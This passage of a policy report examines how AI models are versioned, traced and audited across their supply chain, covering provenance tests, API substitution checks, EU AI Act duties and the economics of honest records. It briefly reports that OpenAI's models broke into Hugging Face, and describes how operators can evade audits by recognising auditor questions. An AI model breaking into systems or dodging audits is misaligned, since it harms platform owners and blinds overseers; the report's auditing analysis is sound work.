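An operator can quantise the invented model, rounding its weights from 16 bits each to four, which shrinks the file from 400 gigabytes to 100 and makes answers cheaper to produce. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the compressed copy often keeps the original's name. The effect on quality varies. Cai's team found that rounding to eight bits barely changed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a general knowledge test, from 78.2 to 77.8 per cent. The score of an 8-billion-parameter version on a mathematics test fell from 20.4 to 15.2 per cent.

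A fine-tuned copy is a new model, even if the extra training was brief. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning on one subject affects answers on others, so the original's safety test results may not hold for the copy.

A new system prompt doesn't change the weights or their hash, so a record of the weights alone would not show the change. If a router sends some questions to a cheap model and others to an expensive one, the hospital has no single model to identify, and the operator has to record which model produced each answer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes substitution, where a different model serves all the traffic, from dilution, where it serves only part.

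An operator should record every change that can affect answers, because the old configuration may be impossible to reconstruct later. It should run new tests only if the change could alter a result that someone relies on. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt needs only a record, while compressing a model that a hospital uses also needs new tests. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk systems. It treats a change as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance, or if it changes the system's intended purpose.

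### Signatures and family trees for downloadable models

Someone who downloads a model can hash the files and compare the hashes with the publisher's signed list. NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators must still enforce the check manually when a server downloads a model, so they can easily skip it.

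The publisher's signature also covers only the publisher's own files. If a volunteer compresses the model and uploads the result, the original signature no longer matches. The volunteer can sign the new file, but that signature shows who uploaded it, not what they made it from. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". But compression is easier to check than training because it can be made to give the same result every time. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore suggest checking such steps by hash. Anyone with the original file and the volunteer's exact settings could repeat the compression and compare the hashes.

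Many downloadable models have no written history to check. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, hosted about 2.9 million in July 2026. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that over 60 per cent of the site's models had no model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. A card often helps to identify a model's parent, the model from which it was made. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that lists the model names mentioned in a card. The program found the right parent in 54.3 per cent of 2,055 cases.

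*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) used configuration files as well as cards and reports a much higher figure, with a possible parent for 93.46 per cent of the models in its dataset. The parent entries were raw and still needed checking, and the models were a different selection, so the result doesn't contradict the others.

Links to training data and finished products are weaker. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 152,246 models, comprising those that at least one user had liked and the models they descended from. They could link only 39,942 of these (26 per cent) to a training dataset. Of the applications built on openly licensed models with a proper copyright notice, only 5.75 per cent had kept the notice, although the licences require it.

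### Testing whether one model comes from another

A developer may have reason to hide that its model was derived from another. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE closely resembled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. A statistical pattern in the two models' weights had a correlation of 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

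*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a public tool for such disputes. Fine-tuning barely changes most weights, so the tool samples weights at the same positions in both models and compares them. It also compares broader patterns that survive heavier training. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes.

The tool picked the right parent for all 13 derived models in its main test and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. With so few cases, and if the pairs were independent, these results are also consistent with a false-match rate of up to about 2.8 per cent and a detection rate as low as 79 per cent. At that false-match rate, a scan of 100,000 unrelated pairs would produce about 2,800 false matches.

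The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Deliberately rearranging the weights can defeat most of the tool's comparisons. Like every method that compares weights, it also can't detect distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, so the new model may learn a great deal from the old one without sharing any of its weights.

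If the suspect model's weights are secret, an auditor can compare its outputs with those of other models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random, unfinished phrases to the suspect, its possible parent and several unrelated models. They count how often the suspect's next token matches each other model's. If it matches the possible parent's significantly more often than every unrelated model's, they conclude that the suspect is derived from that parent.

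In trials with over 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs that the test flagged were actually related, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of all related pairs. These results are good enough to justify asking a company for its training records. They are weaker grounds for a lawsuit, because the largest models tested had 4 billion parameters and nobody was trying to evade the test. In a search through mostly unrelated models, a larger share of the matches would also be false, because there would be more unrelated pairs to flag by mistake.

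### Audits of models behind an interface

Most users of frontier models can't inspect the weights, and they can't rely on asking the model what it is. When Cai's team told three other models in the system prompt that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models became much less likely to identify themselves correctly. Direct questions about size or compression got reliable answers less than 5 per cent of the time.

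A better method is to send the same prompts many times to the official interface and the suspect one, and measure how much the two sets of answers differ. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the sets to see how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. In another method, fingerprinting, the auditor asks questions that different models tend to answer differently, and matches the answers to a library of answers from known models.

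In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used both methods on three unofficial resellers of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Of 24 interfaces, 11 failed the fingerprint check and three more differed markedly from the official version. To measure the methods' error rates, they also set up six interfaces of their own, three that served the advertised model and three that substituted another. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions, while comparing answers wrongly flagged 4.7 per cent and missed 18.7 per cent.

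At those rates, false alarms would explain about one of the 11 failures. Cost-cutting doesn't explain all the rest, because in two cases the fingerprint matched a larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check but answered only about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent through Google's own interface.

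Compression is harder to detect from text. Cai and colleagues trained programs to distinguish compressed models from the originals, but the programs' accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Comparing sets of answers worked somewhat better for larger models, but not when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy.

*KBF* (2026) reports much better results with questions at the edge of what a model knows. The method detected all 155 substitutions in its main test and raised no false alarms on 16 honest interfaces. In simulations where 15 per cent of the traffic went to another model, it detected the dilution 95 per cent of the time. The tests used replacements that would save a reseller money, so they don't show that the method would detect mild compression. With only 16 honest cases, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 17 per cent.

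A dishonest operator can defeat many of these tests by recognising the auditor's questions and sending only those to the documented model. Auditors therefore need to use questions that look like ordinary use and keep changing them.

### Probabilities, trusted chips and proofs

Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each of several possible next tokens. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token, average the log-probabilities over ten requests, and compare the result with an average from an earlier period. In laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking an interface every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for comparing text.

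Researchers monitored 189 interfaces for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights. When they asked four of the companies about earlier changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software. Because it compares an interface with its own past, it would also miss a substitution that was already in place when monitoring began. It needs log-probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the reachable interfaces on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned them.

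Trusted hardware can sign a hash of the weights and software it loads. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. A check against that list could detect compression, fine-tuning or a new prompt. To detect rerouting, the customer would also need proof that the answer came from the machine that signed the hash.

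The protection reduces output only slightly on busy servers. On one H100, Cai's team measured a 2.9 per cent loss of output with 64 simultaneous requests, but 15.4 per cent with a single request. Asad and Grunseid found similarly small losses on newer chips, though they did not test whether the protection withstands an attacker. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that this approach ties customers to particular Nvidia chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

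Song instead proposes a cryptographic proof for each answer, which keeps the weights and the system prompt secret. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, producing a proof took 450 seconds on a GPU and checking it took about a hundredth of a second. The invented model has over 300 times as many parameters. At the default setting, an operator could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent would require about 6.6 times as much computation for each proof.

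| Check | What it detected in tests | Reported cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting, by Zhang and colleagues | 95% of substitutions | 100 queries per interface | Large drops in quality under the right name |
| Comparing answers, by Zhang and colleagues | 81% of substitutions | 600 requests per interface | Closely related versions, small amounts of dilution |
| Log-probabilities, by Chauvin and colleagues | One step of fine-tuning | 20 one-token requests | A substitution that was there from the start |
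| Trusted hardware, by Cai and colleagues | Not tested, only its cost | 2.9% of output on a busy server | A flaw in the chip, rerouting outside the protected machine |
| Proof for each answer, by Song | Cheating in a set of 14 staged cases | 450 GPU-seconds for a very small model | Cheating on less than half of the work |

These checks are most useful against resellers, because an auditor can compare a reseller's outputs with those from the developer's own interface. If the developer itself serves a cheaper model, the auditor has no independent version to compare it with. The auditor would need the tested weights, or at least a hash of them that the developer had published before release and that trusted hardware could confirm.

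### What developers must tell the firms that build on them

The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give certain information to companies that plan to build it into their own systems. Annex XII lists the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters, and the formats and maximum size of its inputs. Where applicable, it also includes the type and origin of the training data. The information should let these companies understand the model's capabilities and limits well enough to meet their own legal duties. The exemption for free, open-source models applies here too.

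Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years and normally to answer requests from downstream firms within 14 days.

A company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider too. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the invented model, a third is 8 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to fine-tune it on about 6.7 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens uses about 1/200,000 of the original computation, far below the threshold. Changing the system prompt uses no training computation.

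The Commission has a practical reason for setting the threshold so high, since a low one would impose a developer's paperwork on thousands of small firms. But the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of whether it still behaves as documented, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a safety behaviour.

The Act partly fills this gap with separate rules for high-risk systems, which apply later than those for general-purpose models. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on an existing one, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. A hospital that adapted a general chatbot to triage emergency patients could therefore take on the provider's duties, even if it never changed the model's weights.

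### From a complaint back to a version

Suppose the hospital's AI tool misses a patient's heart attack and the patient complains. The hospital can look up when a nurse used the tool and what it answered. The software firm that supplied the tool needs a log linking that answer to the system prompt, the search documents and the name of the model requested. That name may be an alias, such as "latest", so the model's developer or its cloud partner has to say which version the alias pointed to at that minute. The developer can then find the tests for that version. If any of these companies kept no log, the investigation may stop there.

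Logs may also be deleted before they are needed. The AI Act requires companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but patients may sue years later. A hospital that receives a serious complaint should therefore immediately ask every supplier to preserve its logs.

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to a harm that require different amounts of tracing. Recourse stops the harm, which the hospital can do by switching off the tool. Repair corrects the harm and may require help from the firm that caused the fault. Reparation compensates the patient, so someone has to establish who was responsible. Prevention keeps the harm from occurring and may require warning every other hospital that uses the same version.

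An incident at xAI shows how such a trace can work inside a single company. In May 2025, users of the social network X noticed that the Grok chatbot was bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI announced that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation. It began publishing its system prompts and promised to review future changes beforehand. Chauvin's team counts three incidents in 2025 in which xAI gave users on X a modified prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

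The users' screenshots were good evidence of what the bot had written, but only xAI's internal records could show who had changed the prompt and when. The public therefore has the company's account of the cause but no independent check. A hash of the weights would not have revealed the change, which was reportedly to the prompt. An audit of xAI's developer interface might also have missed it, because the change affected the bot on X.

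### Frequent updates and version logs

Developers can object that they update their systems too often for such records to stay accurate. Cesarano and Monperrus mention a widely cited case in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent in three months. They present it as an update that customers couldn't reverse, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the test compared two openly different versions. Customers can avoid some unexpected changes by requesting a dated version instead of an alias, for as long as the developer keeps it available.

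The best reply to the objection is a version log in which the operator adds a line for every change and never alters earlier lines. Each line gives the time, the component, the old and new hashes, and any tests that the operator repeated. Cesarano and Monperrus also propose tagging every answer with the versions that produced it, which they say mainstream software doesn't yet do. Storing the tags would be cheap, since a 32-byte hash of the full configuration for each of the invented developer's 125 billion replies a year would fill 4 terabytes.

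A log helps more with outdated descriptions of a model than with outdated test results, because developers cannot repeat months of safety testing after every small change to a prompt. They can rerun a short, fixed set of tests after each change and save the full set for new weights, as long as the log shows which tests apply to which version.

The operator writes the log, so it could also leave out an embarrassing change. Outsiders can check for some omissions with the cheap hourly monitoring that Chauvin and colleagues developed. If an interface's log-probabilities shift on a day when the log has no entry, an auditor can ask the operator what changed.

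## Whether an end-to-end record would make companies accountable

An auditor who notices an unexplained change in a deployed model can ask the operator about it, but the operator may refuse to answer. A company can keep an excellent record and still never have to answer for what it shows. The case for an end-to-end record, running from the mine to the user, rests on five premises:

1. Companies can record the facts that matter at each stage.
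2. Investigators can join the records of different companies.
3. Someone independent can check the records.
4. Someone with power acts on what the records show.
5. The gain exceeds the cost.

If all five premises are true, a company that causes harm can expect someone to find out and make it pay for the harm or change its practices. The argument fails wherever a premise is false, so it may fail for labellers' wages but still hold for chips.

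### Recording the facts and joining them up

Companies can record most of the relevant facts as they arise, except for a few that nobody knows, such as how much each source contributed to an answer. Giving every model and dataset a version and a date solves much of the problem of loops that Hopkins and colleagues raise. A model trained in March can learn only from text that existed by then, so the loop becomes a long series of steps. Their other objection, that different sources can lead to the same output, doesn't apply to a record made during training.

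Technical logs also tend to leave out who made a decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a gap between general calls for traceability and the tamper-evident logs companies would need, and suggests linking each technical change to its approvals and waivers. If an operator compressed the hospital's model, a court would want to know who approved the change and whether that person had waived a safety test.

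Joining the records is harder. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that in-toto and SLSA were designed for steps with a single parent and a repeatable result, but developers may merge several models into one and can't repeat a training run exactly. Model cards and AI bills of materials describe individual items without connecting them. Companies would also have to agree on what each one attests, in how much detail, and who may read it.

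The size of supply chains is another obstacle. Thomas and colleagues cite Intel, which needed more than four years to understand its own supply chain of over 19,000 suppliers in 100 countries.

A product can be traced without anyone seeing its whole supply chain at once. European food law requires each business to be able to name its immediate suppliers and the businesses it supplies, and inspectors follow contaminated food from one business to the next. AI could be traced the same way if companies used common identifiers for chips, datasets and models. But a trace through six companies works only if all six have kept good records. If each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the trace succeeds only 53 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it succeeds 94 per cent of the time.

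### How much an outsider can check

An auditor depends on the company for access to most of the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to trust the company.

| Level | Estimated cost | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment |
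| 2 | $1 million or more | Careless safety work, selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
| 4 | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

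Auditors today reach Level 1 at best, where they accept most of the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues think Level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and Level 4 late that year, but only if large investments begin soon. They also estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, so staff are scarce.

For now, an outside auditor probably couldn't expose a carefully falsified training record. But auditors can already check narrower claims, for example by counting chips, comparing a payroll with payslips, or testing whether a file matches its hash.

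### Whether anyone acts, and at what cost

The American mineral law shows that a record can exist without consequences. Companies filed reports for years while regulators barely enforced the rules, and violence near the mines did not fall.

Buyers and insurers also have power over AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defence, and that insurers use audit results to set prices. A national health service could demand records that a single hospital could not. Pressure from buyers and insurers would work best for harms that they would have to pay for. An underpaid labeller in Nairobi bears the harm herself, so an insurer has little reason to ask about her wages. Her protection depends much more on a regulator or a court.

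The cost of an audit relative to training spending depends heavily on the size of the company. A level 1 audit would add at most 0.9 per cent to the invented developer's $65 million training bill, but it could add 30 per cent for a start-up that spends $2 million on training. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even a basic audit might lead some small companies to give up on a product. They also warn that if audits are optional, responsible developers will pay for them while others save money.

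Governments could limit the burden by placing the heaviest duties on the few companies at control points. The benefits would then probably exceed the costs for chips and large training runs, where a small number of records covers much of the activity. Nobody has shown that they would for a complete record of every mine, labelling firm and hospital.

### What AI assurance overlooks

Even a well-enforced audit can't help with harms it doesn't cover. AI assurance means the assessments, audits and certificates intended to show that a system is lawful or ethical, or that it works as claimed. Thomas and colleagues argue that most of it concerns harm to individuals once a system is in use, such as a biased loan decision. It largely ignores harm to communities and the environment during development, including pollution from mines and exploitative labelling work. A system could therefore pass as "ethical"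 even if its supply chain caused these harms.

They reviewed four methods that other industries use for such harms. In an impact assessment, a company tries to predict the effects of a project before it starts. Assessments of AI's environmental effects have focused on energy and carbon, with much less on water, mining and wildlife.

The second method, sustainability reporting and auditing, is common among AI companies, but the standard frameworks don't capture AI's effects well. Google published at least 17 sustainability reports in 2021. Thomas and colleagues cite a study that found very little in Microsoft's reporting about the specific harms its AI systems might cause.

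Sustainable investors could put pressure on companies, but their criteria apply to a whole company, while most measures of AI apply to a single algorithm. These investors have also traditionally considered a harm only if it could affect financial returns. Certification has mostly covered finished systems, with a few exceptions such as Fairwork's scores for labelling platforms.

Thomas and colleagues conclude that these methods are either immature when applied to AI or unsuitable in their present form. That conclusion is now somewhat dated for carbon, because researchers have since published much more detailed life-cycle assessments. It still holds for labelling, where checks are voluntary and cover few companies.

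Cobalt from a dangerous mine may end up in a phone as easily as in a data centre, so these harms are arguably not specific to AI. Thomas and colleagues say companies should extend their existing supply-chain checks instead of building separate ones for AI. This is sensible, since Nvidia's mineral report already covers its accelerators. They also warn against treating each harm separately. A developer that switches to renewable power may need more batteries, which can increase demand for cobalt. They therefore propose a single assessment of social, environmental and economic effects.

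Later work has extended the criticism to chip factories. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues note that large technology companies disclose carbon emissions voluntarily and choose what to include. They also cite a 2020 study of chip industry workplaces, in which only 29 per cent of the chemical ingredients had an official exposure limit. Even if a factory recorded every substance its workers breathed in, an inspector would have no limit to compare the figures with for most of those substances.

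Brundage and colleagues call their audits "upstream" because the developer is upstream of the companies that build products on its models. The audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI, but not mines or wages.

### Certifying what buyers can't see

Customers can't observe how a developer collected its data or how much carbon the training emitted, which makes these credence properties. Matus and Veale (2022) argue in *Certification systems for machine learning* that this should determine which industries the designers of AI certification learn from.

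Much of the early work on certifying AI came from bodies that write networking standards, such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Companies have to follow those standards because a laptop that ignores the Wi-Fi standard can't join the network, and its owner will return it. A model trained on pirated books still works, so nothing comparable forces its developer to comply. Matus and Veale therefore predict in a 2021 preprint that the networking approach will probably fail for credence properties, which buyers can't verify even after using a product. They recommend learning instead from sustainability schemes, particularly those for commodities, which have long dealt with such properties and with poor workers at the far end of the supply chain.

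A shared format for AI bills of materials might create some of the missing pressure. If hospitals' software would not load any model without a bill of materials, developers would have to supply one. But the software could check only that the developer had filled in the fields, so Matus and Veale's argument still applies to the accuracy of the entries.

A stronger objection is that commodity schemes haven't worked very well, as experience with gold and factory audits shows. People designing a record for AI may learn as much from these failures as from the schemes' methods. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government unit RTAU, warns of a "race to the bottom", in which low-quality certificates also undermine trust in the good ones. It recommends complaint procedures and removing certifiers that perform badly. Entry requirements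 should be strict enough to keep out incompetent certifiers without excluding every newcomer.

### Why an honest record needs an incentive

If buyers can't see the truth, a company may profit from writing a false record. A purely financial calculation favours honesty only if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from falsifying

Suppose the invented developer has a turnover of $5 billion and could save $40 million by recording unlicensed text as licensed. The maximum EU fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $150 million, so the chance of detection and punishment would have to exceed about 27 per cent for the expected fine to outweigh the saving.

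That chance depends on several things going right. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a regulator examines the record, a 40 per cent chance that the examination exposes the lie, and a 75 per cent chance that a fine follows. The overall chance of a fine is then 15 per cent, so the expected fine is $22.5 million, less than the developer gains by lying. To deter lying without improving these odds, the fine would have to exceed $267 million, which the law doesn't allow. If the regulator examined every developer's record, the overall chance would double to 30 per cent and the expected fine would be $45 million, slightly more than the gain.

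Real companies don't calculate this precisely, and many have other reasons to be honest, including their reputation and their employees' consciences. The calculation still shows why more frequent checks can be more useful than a higher maximum fine.

A company can also avoid lying by keeping no records. In the *Bartz* case, evidence of what Anthropic had downloaded contributed to a $1.5 billion settlement, so other companies' lawyers will know that records can be used against them. If there is no penalty for missing records, a developer with something to hide will keep as few as it can. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. A law could treat missing records the same way, and reduce the fine for a company that reports its own mistake before anyone else finds it.

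The chance of detection also depends on who pays the auditor. In Gujarat, plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. A reform that the researchers tried on 233 of 473 plants made the auditors report more truthfully. According to 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes, the reform also led plants to pollute less.

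This is unusually good evidence that honest checks can change what companies do as well as what they report. The reform combined random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, so comparing the two groups can't show how much each contributed. Gujarat also had a legal limit and a regulator to enforce it, but generally no law or regulator requires, for example, that labellers be paid a living wage.

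AI developers and charitable donors pay for most independent assessments of AI today. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry, but don't recommend one because there is little evidence on which works best. Money is unlikely to be the main difficulty, since a levy of 0.02 per cent on the invented developer's turnover would raise $1 million, about the price of a level 2 audit. Assigning auditors to developers at random would be harder, because an auditor who had just seen one developer's secrets might be sent to its closest rival. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke the accreditation of firms that did poor work.

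### Who should hold the record

The simplest arrangement is for each company to hold its own record. Rivals cannot see the record or the trade secrets in it, and a government can read it only by using its legal powers. A small company needs little more than storage and a standard form. But a company under investigation controls the evidence and may delete it.

An industry body could provide shared software and spread the cost, which would help small companies most. But its members compete, so they would worry about leaks, and the largest could write rules that favor themselves. A government would also need to make only one demand, to the industry body, to get information about the whole industry.

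A government office can compel companies to file records and punish those that don't. It can also exempt small companies or let them file a shorter form. Keeping the records secret is harder to guarantee, because one break-in could expose every developer's records. Officials might also use the records to help a favoured national company. Foreign developers would have good reason to fear this, and a Chinese company would be very unlikely to give its training logs to the US government.

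An international body would be the natural choice to hold records for a treaty, because no state would trust its rival to keep them. It would also face the most legal obstacles. Brundage and colleagues point out that China requires companies to store "important data" locally and restricts its transfer abroad, while American export controls can limit which foreign nationals may see certain information. Such a body would do little for an injured patient, who needs a court in their own country. It could exempt small companies by setting a high enough threshold.

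No single holder is good at everything, so a developer could keep the detailed records itself and deposit an encrypted copy of the important parts with an independent holder. It would publish a hash of the copy so that nobody could alter it later without detection. It would also split the decryption key into three parts, shared among itself, the holder and a court, with any two parts enough to open the file. The holder couldn't read the logs alone, but it could open them with the court even if the developer objected.

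The law would list the grounds for opening a file, such as a serious accident or a contradiction between two companies' records. Only investigators would see the contents. During mergers, companies already use "clean teams" of people who may read confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. The deposit could also be small. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of the invented model's 100,000 training files would take up 3.2 megabytes. The developer would keep the 80 terabytes of text and have a duty to preserve it.

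Sealing has two weaknesses. The developer could deposit an encrypted file full of nonsense, and nobody would know until an accident happened. And some harms, such as underpaid labelling, never give anyone cause to open the file, because the evidence is inside it. Opening a few files at random every year would reduce both problems. Software buyers use a similar arrangement, called escrow, to get a supplier's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt, but escrow appears to be untried for frontier training records.

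### The institutions that exist now

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers over the developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can also restrict access to a model. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three new complaint channels: one for the public, one for companies that build on a model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

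The office has few people to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Gao also quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The office's requests to developers in August are encouraging, though they fall short of penalties.

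The AI Office can examine only part of a model's supply chain. It can demand documents on training data, computing power and energy, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) adds that model providers must have a copyright policy. None of these duties requires a developer to trace its chips or minerals, or to show what labellers earned. Rules for certain high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, which could include the hospital's AI tool.

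Certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is voluntary. An outside certifier checks whether the company has suitable policies and follows them. The standard's controls include recording where data came from and managing suppliers, so certification can cover earlier stages of the supply chain. However, a company chooses which of its activities the certificate covers and may leave out controls if it justifies doing so. It also normally chooses and pays the certifier. The certificate is therefore much stronger evidence that a company has a procedure for recording data sources than that a particular record is true. Thomas and colleagues nevertheless want governments to encourage certification, because companies can combine it with ISO's environmental and health and safety standards.

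President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the newest arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee at the company. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

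On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold a board review by then. An auditor hired in December could therefore spend a month without a minimum standard to audit against.

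The accord doesn't cover the chip supply chain. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying that the auditors will "monitor model safety", and the controls concern dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. Nvidia is one of the six signatories, but the accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, so Nvidia's auditor doesn't have to find out where the company's chips went.

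| Institution | What happens to a company that refuses | How far upstream it looks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | A fine, or restrictions on its model | Training data, computing power and energy |
| ISO 42001 | It gets no certificate | Procedures for recording data sources and managing suppliers |
| White House accord | No legal penalty | Not beyond the model |
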